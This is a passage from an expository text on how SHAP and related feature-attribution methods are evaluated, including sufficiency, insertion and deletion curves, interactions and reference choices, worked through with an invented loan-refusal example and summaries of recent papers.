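Sufficiency and the removal effect can also rank the same features differently. High credit use counts for 9 points on both measures, whereas the short history counts for 3 on sufficiency and 11 on the removal effect. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) proposes that, in an ideal explanation, necessity and sufficiency should both decrease down the ranking. No ranking of this applicant's features can do that, because high credit use scores higher on sufficiency and the short history scores higher on the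 removal effect.

Duplicated information makes the two measures differ in the opposite direction. *Valid Explanations for Learning to Rank Models* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies models that rank search results. If two features carry the same information, either one may be enough to recover the original order, but removing one changes little because the other remains. The paper calls the removal effect "completeness", which adds another meaning to the word.

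### Insertion and deletion curves

Researchers often test a whole ranking of features rather than a single subset. For the insertion curve, they start from the reference, add features from the highest attribution to the lowest, and record the output at each step. For the deletion curve, they start from the full input and remove features in the same order. If the ranking is good, the insertion curve rises quickly and the deletion curve falls quickly. Sarpong and Commey point out that the test needs no human labels but both curves depend on what replaces the missing features.

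The order matters a great deal when some attributions are negative. These are the applicant's curves for two ways of sorting the same SHAP values:

| Curve | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, highest signed value first | 30 | 42 | 51 | 54 | 63 | 66 | 56 |
| Deletion, highest signed value first | 56 | 44 | 35 | 24 | 23 | 20 | 30 |
| Insertion, largest size first | 30 | 42 | 32 | 41 | 44 | 53 | 56 |
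| Deletion, largest size first | 56 | 44 | 54 | 45 | 34 | 33 | 30 |

The usual summary is the area under each curve, which here is the average height. Signed sorting gives 53.2 for insertion and 31.5 for deletion, sorting by size gives 42.5 and 42.2, and a random order averages 41.4 for both. SHAP charts normally list features by size, so their order is hardly better than chance at driving this applicant's score up or down, even though the SHAP values are exact. Comparing insertion scores therefore requires knowing how the features were sorted.

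Some researchers combine the curves into a single score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area. For the applicant, this score is 21.7 with the signed order and 0.3 with the order by size. The paper scores explanations of 1,000 images using two ways of masking pixels, because earlier work had found the results sensitive to such choices.

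### Sufficient reasons

The letter's two reasons lead to a refusal only because the other four facts come from the reference, where long employment is false. If the applicant has long employment and the other three facts are false, the score is 41. The lender refuses in ten of the 16 possible combinations of the other four facts.

A sufficient reason removes this dependence on the reference. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines it as a set of features that, when fixed at their actual values, keep the prediction the same whatever values the others take. Most authors focus on minimal sets, which lose the guarantee if any feature is dropped. The missed payment, high credit use, short history and many applications form such a set. Together they give 63, and the other two facts can subtract at most 10, so the score never falls below 53. If any one of the four is free to change, the score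 can drop to 44 or lower.

The opposite notion is a contrastive reason, a set of features whose change can alter the decision. Each of the four is a contrastive reason on its own, because setting it to false lowers the score to between 44 and 47. Removing the recent move leaves the score at 53, and removing long employment raises it to 66. Long employment has the second-largest absolute SHAP value, but it is not part of any minimal sufficient reason for this refusal.

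Finding these sets is hard in general because it requires ruling out every possible combination of the remaining features. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast method for models that add up the outputs of one small neural network per feature. The method calculates how far a change in each feature's value could push the output towards the other decision. It then sorts the features by that amount and lets them vary one by one, starting with the smallest, for as long as the decision cannot change.

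The lender's formula works the same way if the short history and the many applications count as one combined feature. The score starts at 56. Changing the missed payment can lower it by 12, the combined feature by 12, high credit use by 9 and the recent move by 3, while changing long employment can't lower it. The prediction stays the same as long as the score falls by less than 6 points. Letting long employment and the recent move vary can lower the score by 3, but letting high credit use vary as well could lower it by 12, so the procedure stops and returns the same four features.

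The sorting also guarantees the smallest possible set. An older method tries to drop features one by one in an arbitrary order. It stops when no remaining feature can be dropped, but a much smaller set may exist. On a credit dataset, the older method kept 12.4 features on average when it went through them in a fixed order, and the new one kept 3.8. On the FICO home-equity credit data, the averages were 15.6 and 5.6, although there the new method took about twice as long.

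Bassan and colleagues also replaced the formal check with 1,000 evenly spaced test values per feature, much as an analyst might when plotting the model. The resulting feature sets were smaller, but only 31% of them were sufficient on the credit data and 25% on the FICO data, because the test values missed narrow peaks and dips in the model's response. A claim that a few features "determine" a decision is therefore weak if it is based on a sample of inputs, even for a model with such a simple structure.

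*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) uses a looser standard. It adds features in order of importance until every record in the dataset with the same values for those features also has the same prediction. The number of features needed measures the ranking's quality. But a subset with unusual values can pass because few or no other records match it.

### Whether SHAP's top features suffice

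*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) defines the probability of sufficiency as the chance that the model gives the same prediction when the subset is fixed and the other features vary at random. This test covers more inputs than a single reference but is weaker than a guarantee over all inputs. If each of the applicant's other facts is equally likely to be true or false, the letter's two reasons have a probability of 10/16 (63%), while the two features with the largest absolute SHAP values, the missed payment and long employment, have a probability of 2/16 (13%).

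Watson and colleagues prove that, for a yes-or-no output, v(S) is a probability of sufficiency. A SHAP value is then the average amount by which a feature increases the sufficiency of the sets it joins. That average covers every set, including many that nobody would show to an applicant, so the k highest-ranked features are not guaranteed to form the best set of size k.

"Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency" tests this on a model of German credit risk and a spam filter. For each prediction, it takes SHAP's top k features, with k from one to nine, and compares their probability of sufficiency with that of the best subset found by the paper's own method, LENS. LENS's subset scored higher at every size. This was close to inevitable, because LENS searches all the subsets for the highest probability of sufficiency. The result does show that SHAP's ranking misses subsets with a higher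 probability of sufficiency, but the problems were small. The test used 50 credit applicants and 25 emails, and the researchers had reduced the emails to a handful of parts such as the sender and the subject line. An exhaustive search is impossible with hundreds of features.

A search can find better subsets than a feature ranking without trying every subset. Singh and colleagues built subsets greedily, adding at each step the feature that best preserved the order of the search results, and report results 10 to 100% better than SHAP's. Hase and colleagues gave several methods the same computing budget on six text-classification datasets, and only their own local search consistently did better than picking subsets at random and keeping the best. The methods it beat included LIME but not SHAP.

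Newer tests give a mixed picture:

- *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compared SHAP's order with a random order. Deleting inputs in SHAP's order damaged the forecasts much faster, and inserting them restored the forecasts much faster. Both differences were statistically significant in all five runs, each with a different random sample as the SHAP reference.
- *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) retrained a classifier of brain-wave recordings on only the top features. With SHAP's top six, it reached 56.2% accuracy, against 62.7% with the six chosen by the paper's own method. Going to eight features left SHAP's figure unchanged and raised the other to 65.1%. On simulated vehicle data, the two methods were level at eight features.
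- *φ-Table* (2025) fitted simple stand-ins for random forests, using SHAP's top three, five or seven features. The largest gain in how well the stand-in matched the forest usually came between three and five, so a list of three often left out something that mattered.

Outperforming a random ordering is weak evidence for SHAP, and most of the comparisons in which SHAP did worse came from researchers proposing a competing method. Together, the results still support the modest conclusion that SHAP's ranking is informative, but a method that searches for a sufficient subset will usually find a better one than the ranking gives.

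The brain-wave test also measures something slightly different from the others, because a retrained classifier can learn new ways to use its six remaining features. Its accuracy shows how much information those features contain, not how the original model used them.

### Inputs that could not occur

Researchers retrain models because every other test in this section can give the model impossible inputs. Suppose the lender's model also used age and years in work. Keeping a 20-year-old applicant's age and taking 25 years of employment from the reference would describe someone who cannot exist. Training data contains no such inputs, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary. SHAP has the same problem, since v(S) is usually computed from mixed inputs of this kind.

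*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises how the remedies developed. Work on the ROAR benchmark showed that accuracy can drop after deletion both because the deleted features mattered and because the new input is unlike the training data. ROAR retrains the model to separate the two effects. Work on ROAD then showed that the shape of the deleted region can itself reveal the answer, so ROAD fills the region with plausible values instead of retraining.

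Hase and colleagues reject the usual objection that it is ambiguous why a trained model lost confidence when its features were replaced. In their view, the replacement caused the drop, and retraining can't show what the original model did because it produces a different model. They think the real problem is that explanations made this way reflect things nobody expects them to. Their example is a model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, an explainer replaces it with a placeholder the model has never seen and compares the two outputs. The output for the placeholder depends largely on the model's random starting weights and its designers' choices, so every importance score is measured from an arbitrary number.

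Their remedy is to train the model from the start on some inputs with most of the words randomly removed, so that such inputs no longer differ from its training data. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. Unlike ROAR, the method can test individual explanations of the model that people actually use, but it cannot be applied to a model that someone else has already trained.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a correction that takes less compute and is applied after training. In one example, a classifier correctly labels a brain scan as a tumour, but changes the label to "healthy" when they black out parts of the scan away from the tumour. Across many scans, most of the errors were also tumours labelled as healthy. They measure this bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked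 and on intact inputs.

Their method, MCal, leaves the model alone and adjusts its output scores. If z is the list of scores for the m classes, MCal replaces it with

Wz + b

where W is an m × m table of numbers and b is a list of m numbers. They choose W and b so that the adjusted prediction for a masked input matches, as nearly as possible, the original prediction for the intact one. With two classes, there are only six numbers to fit, and the fitting problem has no false optima in which to get stuck. Because the bias grows with the amount removed, they recommend a separate correction for each proportion of missing features.

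In tests on medical images, medical questions and patient records, MCal's simple correction often reduced the bias more than retraining did. On the brain scans, SHAP and LIME rankings also had better sufficiency scores after the correction. Part of that improvement is expected, because MCal trains the model to give its original answer when features are missing, which is what the sufficiency score measures. The corrected model also differs slightly from the one that made the decision. And MCal needs the model's raw scores, which some commercial language models don't provide.

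### Attributions fitted to many subsets

The methods so far check a list of attributions after computing it. Haddad and colleagues instead build the list by making the completeness gap small on many subsets at once. They start from the fact that the sum property is easy to satisfy. Anyone can scale a worthless set of attributions to the right total, as long as its original total isn't zero. Even giving each of the applicant's six features an equal 26/6 points (about 4.3) satisfies the sum property exactly.

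Checking subsets shows the errors in the flat list. It assigns 8.7 points to the missed payment and high credit use together, though they raise the score by 21, and 4.3 points to long employment, which lowers the score by 10. The SHAP values differ from the actual change in score by at most 4 points on any subset.

Haddad and colleagues work with images, and their motivating example is a picture of an owl. The model's confidence is 0.8 higher for this picture than for a black image, and the difference stays at 0.8 when they black out any one of three regions around the bird. If no pixel can have a negative attribution, and the attributions of the visible pixels must add up to 0.8 in all four versions, then all the credit has to go to the central strip that is visible every time.

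Their method, SLOC, generates a set M of random masks, runs the model on each masked image, and then looks for the attributions a that minimise

L(a) = 1/(2|M|) × Σₘ (1/|m|) × [r(xᵐ) − a·m]² + λ₁|a| + λ₂TV(a)

Here xᵐ is the image with everything outside mask m blacked out, and r(xᵐ) is the model's output for it minus the output for a black image. The term a·m is the sum of the attributions inside the mask, so the expression in square brackets is the completeness gap. Dividing by |m|, the number of visible pixels, spreads the gap evenly over them. The last two terms favour maps with few large values and smooth transitions, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of these preferences.

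The gap usually can't be zero on every mask. In the loan example, no two fixed numbers can match both the separate and the combined effects of the short history and the many applications. SLOC is designed to keep the gaps small overall, and it doesn't guarantee the sum property even for the whole image.

Haddad and colleagues compared SLOC with 14 other methods, though SHAP wasn't one of them. On 10,000 photographs, SLOC's insertion area minus its deletion area was 51.4 for one network and 54.0 for another, against 46.7 and 42.0 for the best rival on each network. Those tests favour SLOC because they black out parts of images, much as SLOC does when it fits its attributions. The margin was smaller on FunnyBirds, an artificial dataset that avoids unfamiliar inputs by including birds with missing parts in the training data. SLOC scored 0.78 against 0.73 on one network and 0.88 against 0.87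 on another. DIX, another method, matched human outlines of the objects better than SLOC did, but a model may not use the whole object.

### Predicting the output from partial information

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, avoid altered inputs altogether. Their method, RoT, never asks what the model would do if a feature were missing. It asks how well somebody who knows only some of the features could predict what the model did. For a model C, it looks for one function per feature such that, for any subset J of the features,

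C(x) ≈ F(Σ_J fⱼ(xⱼ) + G)

where G is the best guess for someone who knows nothing about the case, and F converts the sum to a probability if the model is a classifier. The number fⱼ(xⱼ) is the importance of feature j for this case. To find the functions, RoT minimises

Σ_J Σₓ p^|J| (1 − p)^(d − |J|) × ℓ[C(x), F(Σ_J fⱼ(xⱼ) + G)]

over all subsets J and all cases x in a dataset, where ℓ is a penalty for wrong predictions. The factor in front is the probability of drawing J if each of the d features has a chance p of inclusion. In practice, nobody has to list the subsets. The fitting procedure hides features at random as it goes, a standard technique called dropout.

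The target is always C(x), the model's actual output for the complete case. SHAP and SLOC assess a subset using v(S), the output for an altered case, so they must run the model repeatedly. RoT needs only a record of past decisions, so it can be used on systems that outsiders can't query freely.

Rawal and colleagues compared RoT with SHAP on a language model that predicts the outcome of Indian court appeals. They checked the passages each method marked as important against those marked by human annotators. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, RoT scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74 and LIME 0.62. The difference between RoT and SHAP is small, and agreement with people is not evidence of how the model works. RoT was much faster, taking 1,160 seconds to fit and then less than a ten-thousandth of a second per explanation, while SHAP took 1,320 seconds per case.

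RoT had a clearer advantage on models designed to deceive. These credit and criminal-justice models relied on gender or race for real people but switched to an irrelevant feature when an input looked artificial, as the inputs SHAP generates do. In ten experiments, RoT ranked the sensitive feature first at least 89% of the time. SHAP and LIME did so no more than 5% of the time, with one exception. Unrealistic inputs mislead SHAP most when a model is built to exploit them, and RoT avoids this problem by using only real cases.

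In another experiment, Rawal and colleagues altered a diabetes dataset so that age had no correlation with the disease. RoT gave age almost no importance in the resulting model's predictions, whereas SHAP and LIME gave it some. The researchers count this as a success for RoT because they wanted to learn about diabetes. But SHAP may have been right about the model, since a model can respond to a useless feature.

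The same property limits RoT's use in explaining a refusal. If most of the lender's applicants who had recently moved had also missed a payment, knowing about the move would help to predict a refusal, and RoT could give the move far more weight than its 3 points in the formula. RoT can also give importance to facts that the model never received, which Rawal and colleagues present as a strength for audits. An applicant who asks why the lender refused the loan needs to know which facts changed the score, and a fact that predicts the decision well may not have changed it.

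## What single-feature values leave out when features interact

The hypothetical applicant's short credit history has a SHAP value of 7, but adding or removing this feature always changes the score by either 3 or 11 points. The list of six SHAP values does not show that the effect of one feature depends on another.

### How SHAP divides a joint effect

Researchers call an effect that depends on two or more features together an interaction. To measure one, take the score for the whole group of features and subtract whatever its smaller subsets already account for:

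m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |L|) v(L)

The sum runs over every subset L of the group T, including the empty set and T itself. For the short history and the many applications, m is 42 − 33 − 31 + 30 = 8 points, the last term of the lender's formula. In any model, the score for a set of features is the sum of m(T) over all groups T in that set.

SHAP splits a group's effect equally among its members, as the axioms require. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, a paper about interactions in language models, set out the general rule, which for a single feature is

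φᵢ = Σ m(T) ÷ |T|

where the sum runs over all groups T that contain feature i. This is the rule that divides the lender's 8 points into 4 and 4. A product of three features worth 9 points would give 3 to each, and a product of n features worth c points would give each c/n.

When an effect requires several features together, SHAP divides it among them, so each feature's value shrinks as the group grows, even though every feature remains necessary. Suppose a score rises by 10 points only if ten facts are all true. Each fact has a SHAP value of 1, but removing any one loses all 10 points, and adding any one alone to the reference doesn't change the score. A chart that hid values below 2 would show none of the ten.

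The equal split of a product applies when its features are zero in the reference, as they are for the lender. If the applicant's values are a and b and the reference values are a₀ and b₀, the first feature gets (a − a₀)(b + b₀)/2, because part of the product counts as an individual effect when the reference values are not zero.

### Three models with the same list

Imagine a second lender that uses a formula without a joint term:

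f′ = 30 + 12x₁ + 9x₂ − 10x₃ + 3x₄ + 7x₅ + 5x₆

The reference score is 30 and the applicant's score is 56, as before. The SHAP values are the coefficients, 12, 9, −10, 3, 7 and 5, the same as under the first lender's formula. Every subset's share is therefore the same, whichever denominator the lender uses.

A third lender might treat a short history and many applications as overlapping warnings, so that the second adds little to the first:

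f″ = 30 + 12x₁ + 9x₂ − 10x₃ + 3x₄ + 11x₅ + 9x₆ − 8x₅x₆

The SHAP values are the same again, because each feature now loses 4 points to the joint term. The three formulas disagree as soon as something about the applicant changes:

| Applicant | f | f′ | f″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 56 (refuse) | 56 (refuse) | 56 (refuse) |
| Without many recent applications | 47 (approve) | 51 (refuse) | 55 (refuse) |
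| Without a short history | 45 (approve) | 49 (approve) | 53 (refuse) |
| Without either | 44 (approve) | 44 (approve) | 44 (approve) |

Someone deciding whether to stop applying for credit for a while needs to know which of these formulas the lender uses, and they cannot work that out from a full list of SHAP values. The first lender would approve the new application, and the other two would refuse it.

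For any model, using a person's SHAP values as the coefficients of an additive formula gives a model with the same prediction and the same SHAP values for that person. This is possible because SHAP values don't determine the score of every subset of features. Six features have 64 subsets, each with its own score, but the reference score and the six SHAP values impose only seven conditions on those scores.

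SHAP values for many applicants distinguish the first two formulas. An applicant with a short history but few recent applications gets a SHAP value of 3 for the history under f and 7 under f′. Plotting this value for everyone with a short history would show two levels under f and one under f′. An applicant who receives a refusal letter can't make this comparison because they see only their own SHAP values.

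The third formula also shows that a subset share can overstate how much a short list of features captures. If the lender listed the joint effect separately, the formula's contributions would be 12, 9, −10, 3, 11, 9 and −8, with an absolute total of 62. The missed payment and the high credit use make up 34% of that, compared with 46% of the SHAP total. The SHAP share is higher because the −8 partly cancels the 11 and the 9 within the SHAP values, which makes the denominator smaller.

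*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers attach information to SHAP values showing whether the values connect to the prediction at all. Providers can supply this information only if the model has no strong interactions. The paper also points out that SHAP values can be uninformative about complex models without any interactions, which is the subject of a formal theorem.

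### SHAP as the best additive fit

Another way to see what the list leaves out is to treat it as an approximation. An additive explanation predicts the score for any subset by starting at the reference score and adding the values of the features in it. As in Lundberg and Lee's regression method, SHAP has the smallest weighted error among all the lists that get the empty and the full set exactly right:

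Σ w(|S|) × [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_S φᵢ]²

The outer sum runs over all the other subsets. The weight w(s) is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose s − 1 items from d − 2. With six features, it is 1 for subsets of one or five features, 1/4 for two or four, and 1/6 for three. Van Batenburg proves this by using the exact-match condition to eliminate a variable and solving the remaining equations.

The error on each subset is its completeness gap, which for the invented applicant is 4 points on half of the subsets. The weighted sum of the squared gaps is 160, and no other list gives a lower one. For example, moving one point from the short history to the many applications raises the sum to 170. For f′ the error is zero, so the size of the residual (the leftover error) distinguishes the two models even though their lists are identical.

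A raw figure of 160 is hard to judge, so researchers usually report R², the share of the variation in v across subsets that the explanation reproduces. With all 64 subsets weighted equally, the lender's scores have a variance of 106 and the SHAP list has a mean squared error of 8, so R² is 92%. An additive fit that did not have to match the reference score and the applicant's actual score exactly could reach 96% by starting from 28 instead of 30, but it would be off by 2 points on both scores and would lose the sum property.

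R² falls much further when a model consists mostly of interactions. If the lender's formula contained only the term 8x₅x₆, the SHAP list would have an R² of 33%. For a product of three features, R² would be −90%, so predicting the same average score for every subset would be more accurate than adding up SHAP values.

Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), who present the *shapiq* software package for computing interactions, cite "Shapley Residuals" (Kumar and colleagues, 2021) among work on the limits of single-feature values. A simple residual for one feature is the spread of its marginal contributions around its SHAP value. This spread is zero for the missed payment and 4 for the short history. Printing it beside each SHAP value would at least show readers which values are averages of very different effects.

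### Values for pairs and larger groups

The obvious remedy is to give interactions entries of their own. For two features i and j, and a set S that contains neither, the interaction is

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

A positive result means that the two features reinforce each other, and a negative one means that they overlap. A Shapley interaction value averages this quantity over all the sets S. The quantity is 8 for every S when the pair is the short history and the many applications, and zero for every other pair. Listing the interaction separately gives 12, 9, −10, 3, 3, 1 and 8. These values still add up to 26, and they now reproduce all 64 scores.

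When three or more features interact, a list that stops at pairs has to assign their joint effect to the smaller terms it does include, and the available indices do so differently. For a model whose only term is 9x₁x₅x₆, the Shapley–Taylor index gives 3 points to each of the three pairs and nothing to single features. The faithful Shapley index, which minimises the weighted error above, gives 4.5 to each pair and −1.5 to each feature. Both lists add up to 9. The negative values offset the excess in the pairs and do not mean that any feature lowers the score.

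Muschalik and colleagues measured how much the fit improves as an explanation includes larger groups of features. Adding pairs to single features greatly improved the fit in real applications, but models dominated by larger interactions needed larger groups. The researchers also warn that long lists of interactions may overload users. Six features form 15 pairs, and the 17 columns of Pratama and Tseng's lending model form 136.

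Like exact SHAP values, exact interaction values need the score of every subset, so the shapiq benchmark stores complete results only for problems with up to 16 features, which have 65,536 subsets. Tree ensembles are an exception because an algorithm can exploit their structure, as Tree SHAP does. For other models, methods that go through every group up to some size quickly become impractical, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five.

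Statisticians separated individual from joint effects long before SHAP. The functional ANOVA, which dates to a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding, splits a model into a constant, a function of each feature, a function of each pair and so on. Each function averages to zero over a population. Suppose that each of the lender's six facts is true of half the population, independently of the others. The average score is then 41. For the applicant, the single-feature functions equal 6, 4.5, −5, 1.5, 3.5 and 2.5, and the function of the interacting pair equals 2. Together they raise the score from 41 to 56.

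Herren and Hahn (2022) show in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* that SHAP divides these pieces among the features. If the population is the reference, each feature keeps its own piece and SHAP splits the pair's 2 points equally, so the short history gets 4.5 and the many applications get 3.5. Changing the reference makes the lists for f and f′ differ, but the underlying problem remains, because the formula 26 + 12x₁ + 9x₂ − 10x₃ + 3x₄ + 9x₅ + 7x₆ now has the same list as f.

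The functional ANOVA also measures how much interactions matter across a population. When features are independent, the variances of the pieces add up to the model's variance. For the lender, the pair's piece accounts for 4 of the total variance of 106, so 96% of the variance in scores is additive.

### Finding interactions in language models

Interactions are hard to avoid in text. In Kang and colleagues' example, "Her acting never fails to impress", single-feature methods give positive values to both "never" and "fails", although each word is negative alone and only the pair is positive. Hiding "never" changes the model's prediction from positive to negative.

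The number of possible groups of words grows exponentially with the length of a document, so a long document has far too many to test. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) describes the same growth for interactions among training examples and among a model's internal components. SPEX, Kang and colleagues' method, relies on the observation that only a few interactions usually matter and that most of those involve few words. It runs the model on thousands of copies of the text with different words hidden, choosing the combinations according to an error-correcting code, the kind used to repair garbled messages. Each strong interaction makes the model's output rise and fall in its own pattern across the copies, and decoding that pattern identifies the words involved without testing every group.

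Kang and colleagues tested the results by hiding random sets of words and comparing the model's real output with the output that each explanation predicted. These are the average R² values for a sentiment classifier on film reviews:

| Words in the review | SHAP | LIME | Shapley interactions up to pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 32–63 | −0.25 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
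| 128–255 | −3.94 | 0.63 | too costly | 0.82 |
| 1,024–2,047 | −17.31 | 0.59 | too costly | 0.71 |

The SHAP column makes additive explanations look worse than they are. The test hides about half the words at a time, whereas SHAP's weights favour subsets that keep nearly all or nearly none of them. SHAP must also match the model's output on the full text exactly, and for long reviews its values are only estimates. LIME is also additive but doesn't have to match that output exactly. Its scores of around 0.6 better indicate how much a list of single words can capture here, and they leave more than a third of the variation unexplained.

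Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, provide better evidence that the additive form itself limits the fit. As they increased the number of model runs, the R² of an additive regression levelled off while their own method kept improving, so a shortage of data alone does not explain the additive fit. Their method uses the fact that interactions among larger groups of features tend to come with interactions among smaller groups within them. In two tasks, they took the groups of words with the strongest interactions and left out one word at a time. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the strongest.

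Tree ensembles are good at learning effects that build up in this way. ProxySPEX therefore trains one to predict the language model's output from which words are hidden, then extracts the interactions from the trees. It needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX for an equally accurate explanation, and about 200 terms were enough. SPEX needs about 16,000 runs for a text of ten words and 43,000 for one of a thousand.

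Interactions sometimes suggest a different explanation for an error than single-word values do. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative values to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", and these words roughly match the wording of the original puzzle. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the familiar version. That is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training data.

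These methods still leave a good deal unexplained. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test that requires counting and arithmetic, SPEX's R² ranged from 0.48 to 0.67 and LIME's from 0.29 to 0.46. SPEX can also fail if a model's output depends on many interactions. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that people are slow to understand a long list of word groups.

### Credit for groups of features

Combining several features into one avoids some of these difficulties. If the lender combines the short history and the many applications into a single feature worth 12 points, the five contributions are 12, 9, −10, 3 and 12. They predict the score correctly for every subset that includes both facts or neither.

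*Sum-of-Parts (2023)* gives a mathematical argument for attributing outputs to groups of features. It considers products of d features and adds up an explanation's errors over all subsets. For deletion, the values of the removed features should sum to the drop in output. Removing any one feature reduces the product to zero, and so does removing all of them. Each feature's value would therefore have to equal the sum of all the values, which is impossible for a nonzero product of two or more features. The paper calculates the smallest possible total error and conjectures that it grows exponentially with the number of features.

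For insertion, a single product causes little trouble, because a list of zeros is right for every subset except the full one. For a sum of two products, the smallest total error grows exponentially again, by about 22% for each extra feature, according to a curve fitted to the paper's calculations. But the number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so on that trend the average error per subset falls. The result rules out an explanation that is right for every subset, but it is weaker evidence of how wrong a typical prediction from the explanation would be. The paper's remedy is a neural network that learns groups of features during training and attributes its predictions to them.

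*Why Groups Matter (2024)* considers a lending model with two features about past-due payments, where more of either always raises the estimated probability of default. Under two common attribution methods, one of them a Shapley value with a single reference, the combined attribution for these features can drop sharply for a candidate with more past-due payments. The paper proposes that a group's attribution should rise whenever the value of one of its features does. Otherwise, a borrower comparing two explanation letters could conclude that missing another payment had helped.

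### How much an additive summary loses in practice

The examples so far show that additive explanations can fail, but the losses on ordinary data are often smaller. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tried to rebuild models' predictions from their explanations. For SHAP, they computed values for many training cases. They then sorted the cases by each feature's value in turn and averaged that feature's SHAP values within up to 20 bins, which gave one curve per feature. To predict a new case, they read a number off each curve and added these numbers, fitting only the overall level.

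They used 13 public datasets and four kinds of model, including random forests and neural networks. For tasks with a yes-or-no outcome, they report the AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original black-box models, averaged | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained directly on the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Sum of SHAP curves | 0.895 |
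| Sum of partial dependence curves | 0.890 |
| Linear model trained directly on the outcomes | 0.883 |
| Sum of LIME curves | 0.845 |
| Guessing | 0.500 |

A partial dependence curve shows the average prediction when one feature is set to each of its possible values in turn. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap between the additive methods and the black box to interactions. They also argue that people lose little by using an accurate black box with explanations instead of a simpler model they can read directly.

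The AUC figures support that less strongly than they seem to. A plain linear model with no connection to the black box gets 0.883, so any method was likely to score well. AUC also measures only how well a predictor ranks outcomes. When Selbæk and Hammer compared the rebuilt predictions with the black box's predictions, the SHAP curves had an R² of 0.80, or 0.82 after they refitted the weight of each curve. The curves therefore missed about a fifth of the variation in the black box's predictions, even though they predicted the outcomes nearly as well as the black box did.

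The controls show that the curves carry information. Shuffling the values within each SHAP curve lowered the R² from 0.80 to −0.42. Binning the model's predictions in the same way, without SHAP values, gave an R² of 0.78 on the refitted version of the test, compared with 0.82 for SHAP.

When features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is provably the best possible additive summary, and its shortfall is exactly the interactions' share of the variance. On artificial data with independent features, SHAP scored 0.005 worse than partial dependence. On the real datasets, where features are correlated, SHAP scored 0.096 better, and the additive share of the variance no longer capped an explanation's score. A low score on correlated data therefore can't be attributed to interactions alone.

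Selbæk and Hammer excluded any dataset in which more than 60% of the columns had only two values, because curves over such columns cannot distinguish one method from another. This exclusion matters for lending. It removed a well-known German credit dataset, and all six of the invented lender's features have only two values.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, compared the feature contributions given by explanations with the true contributions, which were known from the model. On 2,000 artificial formulas, every method's errors grew with the number of features and the number and size of the interactions, and SHAP had the smallest errors. On models they trained on housing, criminal-justice and home-equity credit data, SHAP's error was at most 0.003, where 0 means the explained and true contributions are exactly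 proportional.

However, their test checks only the total credit given to interacting features. It compares a model's joint term with the sum of the values that the explanation gives to the features involved. For the lender, it would compare 7 + 5 with 3 + 1 + 8 and find no error. Exact SHAP values always pass, because their total is correct for any group of features that doesn't interact with the rest. The errors that grew with complexity must therefore come from estimating SHAP values, and the near-zero errors on real data don't show how SHAP divides credit within a group.

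An additive summary loses little when joint effects account for a small part of the variation and the summary has to describe many cases on average. The lender's formula meets both conditions. Replacing f with f′ would change the decision for only 2 of the 64 possible applicants. One is the invented applicant without the many recent applications, who scores 47 under f and 51 under f′. The summary is off by 4 points for half of all possible applicants, but the error changes the decision only for those whose scores are close enough to the cutoff of 50.

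## Why the same prediction can get a different list of top features

The invented applicant's SHAP values of 12, 9, −10, 3, 7 and 5 are exact, but only when the applicant is compared with someone for whom none of the six facts is true. If the lender compared the applicant with someone else, retrained its model or reran the calculation with a different random sample, it could give different reasons for the same refusal.

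### What stands in for an absent feature

There are three common ways to fill in the features outside S when computing v(S):

fixed reference: v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest)

marginal sampling: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest) over all records X

conditional sampling: v(S) = average of f(X) over the records X that match the applicant on S

Here x is the applicant, r is one reference record, X is a record from a dataset, and "rest" means the features outside S. Marginal sampling, which many papers call interventional, combines the applicant's known values with the other values from every record, even when the combination makes no sense. Conditional sampling uses only records that resemble the applicant's on the known features.

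Suppose that half of the lender's applicants have missed a payment and 40% have high credit use, and that everyone with high credit use has also missed a payment. Each of the other four facts is true of half the applicants, independently of everything else. The same refused applicant then gets these SHAP values:

| What fills in for absent features | x₁ Missed payment | x₂ High credit use | x₃ Long employment | x₄ Recent move | x₅ Short history | x₆ Many applications | Sum |
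|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference, no facts true | 12 | 9 | −10 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 26 |
| Fixed reference, only the missed payment true | 0 | 9 | −10 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 14 |
| Marginal sampling | 6 | 5.4 | −5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 15.9 |
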